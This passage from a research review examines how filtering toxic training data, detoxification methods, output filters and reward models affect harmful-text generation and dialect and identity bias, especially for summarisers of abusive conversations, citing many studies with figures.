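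The steering results look better than they are, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered C4 model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model then still had a large advantage on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but none on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result doesn't have this problem, since the losses were nearly equal. But the models were very small and no people rated the text, so the paper's claim to have given "a definitive answer" goes too far.

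Studies of harmful requests have found similar results. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often attacks succeeded after further training on maths problems. Using only the safest documents raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful documents that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger lowered it to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

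In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models before any instruction training and found that those trained only on safe text were the least safe. With ordinary sampling, the best approach was to start with safe text and add the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show why removing harmful text may not be enough. They invented a small world of drugs and effects, in which the only forbidden knowledge was which drug causes a given harm. A model that never saw this knowledge stated could still infer it from ordinary warnings about side effects, and one type of attack extracted it 31% of the time. Removing the warnings as well stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

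### The case for filtering

The strongest results in favour of data filtering concern dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list picked out suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them. The filtered models were no worse at other tasks, and they resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that for medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens works better than filtering whole documents.

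O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to toxicity. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on such facts. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence on both sides fairly well. A model can't infer the details of a virus from text that leaves them out, but it can learn most of what it needs to insult someone from ordinary English.

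In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) removed the sentences that a classifier marked as toxic, about 3% of a 100-million-word corpus. The model trained on the remaining text showed less stereotyping and performed only slightly worse. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced stereotyping less, so having less data doesn't fully explain the benefit. They didn't measure how toxic the model's own writing was.

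Rewriting toxic text is a compromise between keeping it and deleting it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the hateful entries produced by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators. They then chose among the versions by toxicity and similarity to the original. After GPT2-XL was trained on the rewritten text, its chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The true improvement may be smaller, because the Detoxify classifier helped choose the rewrites and also measured the result.

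Welbl and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues both found that a model trained on cleaner data writes less toxic text without further training or steering. The two sides disagree about what happens after later training, where the evidence from small models favours keeping some toxic text, preferably with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Current developers often do both, filtering the data and training the model for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the training data and then using a separate model trained for safety as one of Beam's two teachers.

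### Filtering when the source text is abusive

Most developers of summarisers start with a language model that is already trained, so they can filter only the dialogues and summaries used for fine-tuning. A better filter than the obvious one, which drops every pair with a hateful dialogue, drops only pairs whose summary adds hate that the dialogue doesn't contain. This keeps the examples from which a summariser could learn to write "Pete insulted Muslims and threatened Omar".

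A base model whose developer filtered its training data heavily may also be poor at following an abusive conversation, judging by the losses on toxic documents. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier research in which removing toxic text from the training data similarly made models worse at recognising toxicity. A summariser built on such a model could leave out a threat because it didn't recognise it.

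Training a summariser on clean data does not stop it from repeating a slur in the source text. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, and a summariser's prompt always contains the source text. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, the model trained with the strictest data filter still had a 41% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 when the prompt was toxic.

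When an output filter redraws flagged summaries, readers become more likely to get one that omits the abuse. Suppose 80% of a model's summaries of Pete and Omar's conversation report the abuse, and the filter flags all of these. The other 20% leave it out and pass. With up to four draws, the chance that at least one leaves it out is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The share of readers who never learn about the threat rises from 20% to 59%, although the model hasn't changed. If all four summaries fail, a rule that returns the one with the lowest score will probably pick the vaguest.

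Blocking is safer in this case because the reader can see that something is missing. The developer could show a notice that the conversation may contain abusive language, with a link to the original. The developer can also send flagged summaries to a second check that compares them with the source, and release those that accurately report what somebody said.

If people check the summaries, they need a clear rule about quotations. Welbl and colleagues' raters followed instructions adapted from Perspective's, and found it unclear whether quoting toxic text, or reporting neutrally on a crime, should count as toxic. Without such a rule, one reviewer will release the summary that shows Jane what Pete said and another will block it.

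## Errors that fall on particular dialects and groups

The fifth premise, that a developer loses little harmless text, can be true on average even when the loss for one group is heavy. Suppose 2% of harmless summaries mention gay people, and a filter wrongly flags half of those and no other harmless ones. Its error rate across all harmless summaries is 1%, which sounds acceptable.

### Identity words and dialect

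Some of these errors occur because a classifier has accidentally learned to associate identity words with abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn that the word itself is not toxic.

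African-American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. Annotators who don't know it can mistake ordinary remarks for rude ones, and a classifier trained on their labels repeats the mistake. Sap (2019) found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

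The labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap and others, in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar gap with Perspective. It scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The two sets contained different tweets, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap.

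### What detoxification did to the models

These errors can pass from a classifier to a model that learns from it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, an output filter, and two methods that used toxicity data to change the model's word choices as it generated text. None of them was reinforcement learning.

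For every method except the filter, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets written by people. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" compares GPT-2's perplexity on tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. With the detoxification method GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Some of the rise in perplexity came from training on website comments and testing on tweets, but both versions were tweets, so this mismatch doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

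Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the original GPT-2 and the detoxified models, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They judged the text from every detoxification method less toxic than the original model's. But writing quality fell more when the prompt was in African-American English, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern after filtering training data with Perspective. Their unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about the women. It also raised the loss more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest rise was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, so filtering created a new disadvantage. The unfiltered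 model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in white-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

Automatic scores can also show a gap between dialects that human ratings don't confirm. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in both dialects to prompt the model with the strictest data filter. The chance that Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic was 22% for African-American English and 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04. The automatic gap may therefore be mostly classifier error, but the human averages had standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so a real gap of several points is still possible.

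Identity words also became more common among the outputs that Perspective still flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged outputs and 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

A developer might try to avoid the problem by replacing the classifier with a reward model trained on people's preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then converted the prompts and answers into African-American English with a set of rules.

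All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed a PIN in the original version, but scored that answer higher in the converted version.

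The models also scored answers in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African-American English. A summariser trained with such a reward would learn to paraphrase speakers of the dialect instead of quoting them.

Dialect text produced by rules can be unnatural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African-American versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model.

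Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no uniform penalty. Changing only the dialect of a question, while keeping the same correct answer, significantly changed the average reward from eight of ten models. The effects were small, and their direction depended on the subject. Rewards were higher for standard English in questions about algorithms and for African-American English in questions about logic and planning.

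Dialect is only one source of bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Learning from human preferences doesn't by itself remove bias, because the result depends on whose preferences the data contains and which dialects those people used.

### What a biased reward teaches a summariser

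Suppose Sam tells his mother that he is gay and asks whether his boyfriend can come to dinner. She says she is glad he told her and that they are both welcome. A good summary would be "Sam told his mother he is gay, and she invited his boyfriend to dinner." A worse one would be "Sam asked to bring a guest to dinner, and his mother agreed."

Both summaries are harmless, but a classifier biased against the word "gay" might give the good one a hate probability of 0.05 and the worse one 0.01. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass both. But if the reward is the raw "not hate" logit, the worse summary gets a reward about 0.83 higher, assuming the midpoint of the "hate" and "not hate" logits is the same for both summaries.

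If the summariser originally mentions that Sam is gay in 80% of its summaries, perfect training at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of leaving it out by exp(0.83/0.3), or about 16, so the share that mention it falls to 20%. A bias too small to affect a filter can therefore remove the main point of a conversation from most summaries. The size of the effect depends heavily on the reward formula. With the logarithm of P(not hate) as the reward, the two summaries' rewards differ by only 0.04, and the share falls only to 78%.

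A penalty on identity words is the same whether or not the reader needs the information. Leaving out someone's identity is sometimes right. If Sam had only asked what time dinner was, his sexuality would be irrelevant. The penalty might even reduce the needless mentions of ethnicity that AI Forensics found in Apple's summaries.

Dialect usually appears in a summary only in quotations, and a summariser may drop it even without a hate-speech reward. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that standard English continuations were more predictable for all six models tested, even after a passage in African-American English.

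Misreading the dialogue is a more serious risk. In African-American English, "I been paid the rent", with the stress on "been", means that the speaker paid it long ago. A summariser that has seen little of the dialect might write that somebody paid the speaker. Filtering the training data makes such mistakes more likely. If Perspective flagged training texts at the same rates as it flagged tweets, dropping every text that scores above 0.5 would remove 28% of the examples in African-American English and 15% of those in white-aligned English. An output filter that scores the dialogue and summary together would also block more summaries of dialogues in the dialect.

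### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy for bias against identity words is to add harmless examples that contain them to the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 such passages from Wikipedia articles. They assumed the passages were non-toxic, and when they checked a sample of 1,000, 99.5% were. They tested the new classifier on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything". The chance that it scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. That chance barely changed on ordinary comments, and adding the same number of random passages instead didn't help.

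The improvement is real but small, and template sentences are much simpler than summaries. Meta's classifier learned from closer contrasts, in which a small edit reverses the correct label. That may partly explain its good results on HateCheck's harmless cases, but HateCheck doesn't test dialect. Sap proposed telling annotators which dialect a tweet is probably in, which made them significantly less likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. This improves the labels, but a developer would still have to train a classifier on them and test it.

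In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu trained a reward model both to detect toxicity and to identify the genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations that a comment mentions. The second task was meant to reduce bias by stopping the model from treating a mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The model caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a version trained only to detect toxicity, and 89% of its flags were correct, compared with 83%.

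They then used it as the reward to train a small GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty. The chance that Perspective scored at least one of 20 continuations as toxic fell from 45% to 2% for prompts about African Americans and from 37% to 2% for prompts about European Americans. Perplexity stayed close to the original model's or improved for most groups, but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion.

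These results show that PPO can reduce measured toxicity for every group tested, but they don't show that the new reward model reduced bias, because the researchers didn't report false positives for each group or train a second GPT-2 with the ordinary classifier as the reward. The researchers also didn't test dialect or check whether the continuations still discussed the group in the prompt, so a model could do well on both measures by writing fluent text about something else.

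Testing each group separately is the best-established way to find bias, though it doesn't remove the bias. Dixon and colleagues compare the false positive and false negative rates for each identity word with the overall rates. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) adds measures that don't depend on a threshold, and a large set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention.

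The test must also compare scores between groups. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example of a classifier that separates toxic from harmless comments well within each of three groups, but gives harmless comments about short people higher toxicity scores than many toxic comments about others. Checking each group separately would miss this. The comparison is essential when the classifier is used as a reward, because the policy can raise its score by not mentioning a group.

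A developer would need about 630 harmless texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between classifier false positive rates of 7% and 3.5%. It would also help to test the summariser itself by changing only the identity or dialect in a conversation and checking whether the summary keeps the same facts.

Welbl and colleagues argue that some of the lost text shouldn't be generated anyway. In their view, generated text shouldn't contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, because a language model has no identity and so belongs to no such group. They accept that excluding these slurs would be wrong for some applications.

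The rule is reasonable for most summaries, since "Andre greeted Marcus" conveys a friendly greeting without repeating the slur. It works less well if the two friends are discussing the word itself. It also doesn't justify a reward that discourages "gay" or "Muslim", which aren't slurs. The summariser still has to interpret the greeting correctly, or it may write that Andre insulted Marcus.

Current moderation tools often fail to distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with these judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for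 the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory language in the instructions helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang added to the instructions for Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, the model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts but also gave lower scores to real abuse.
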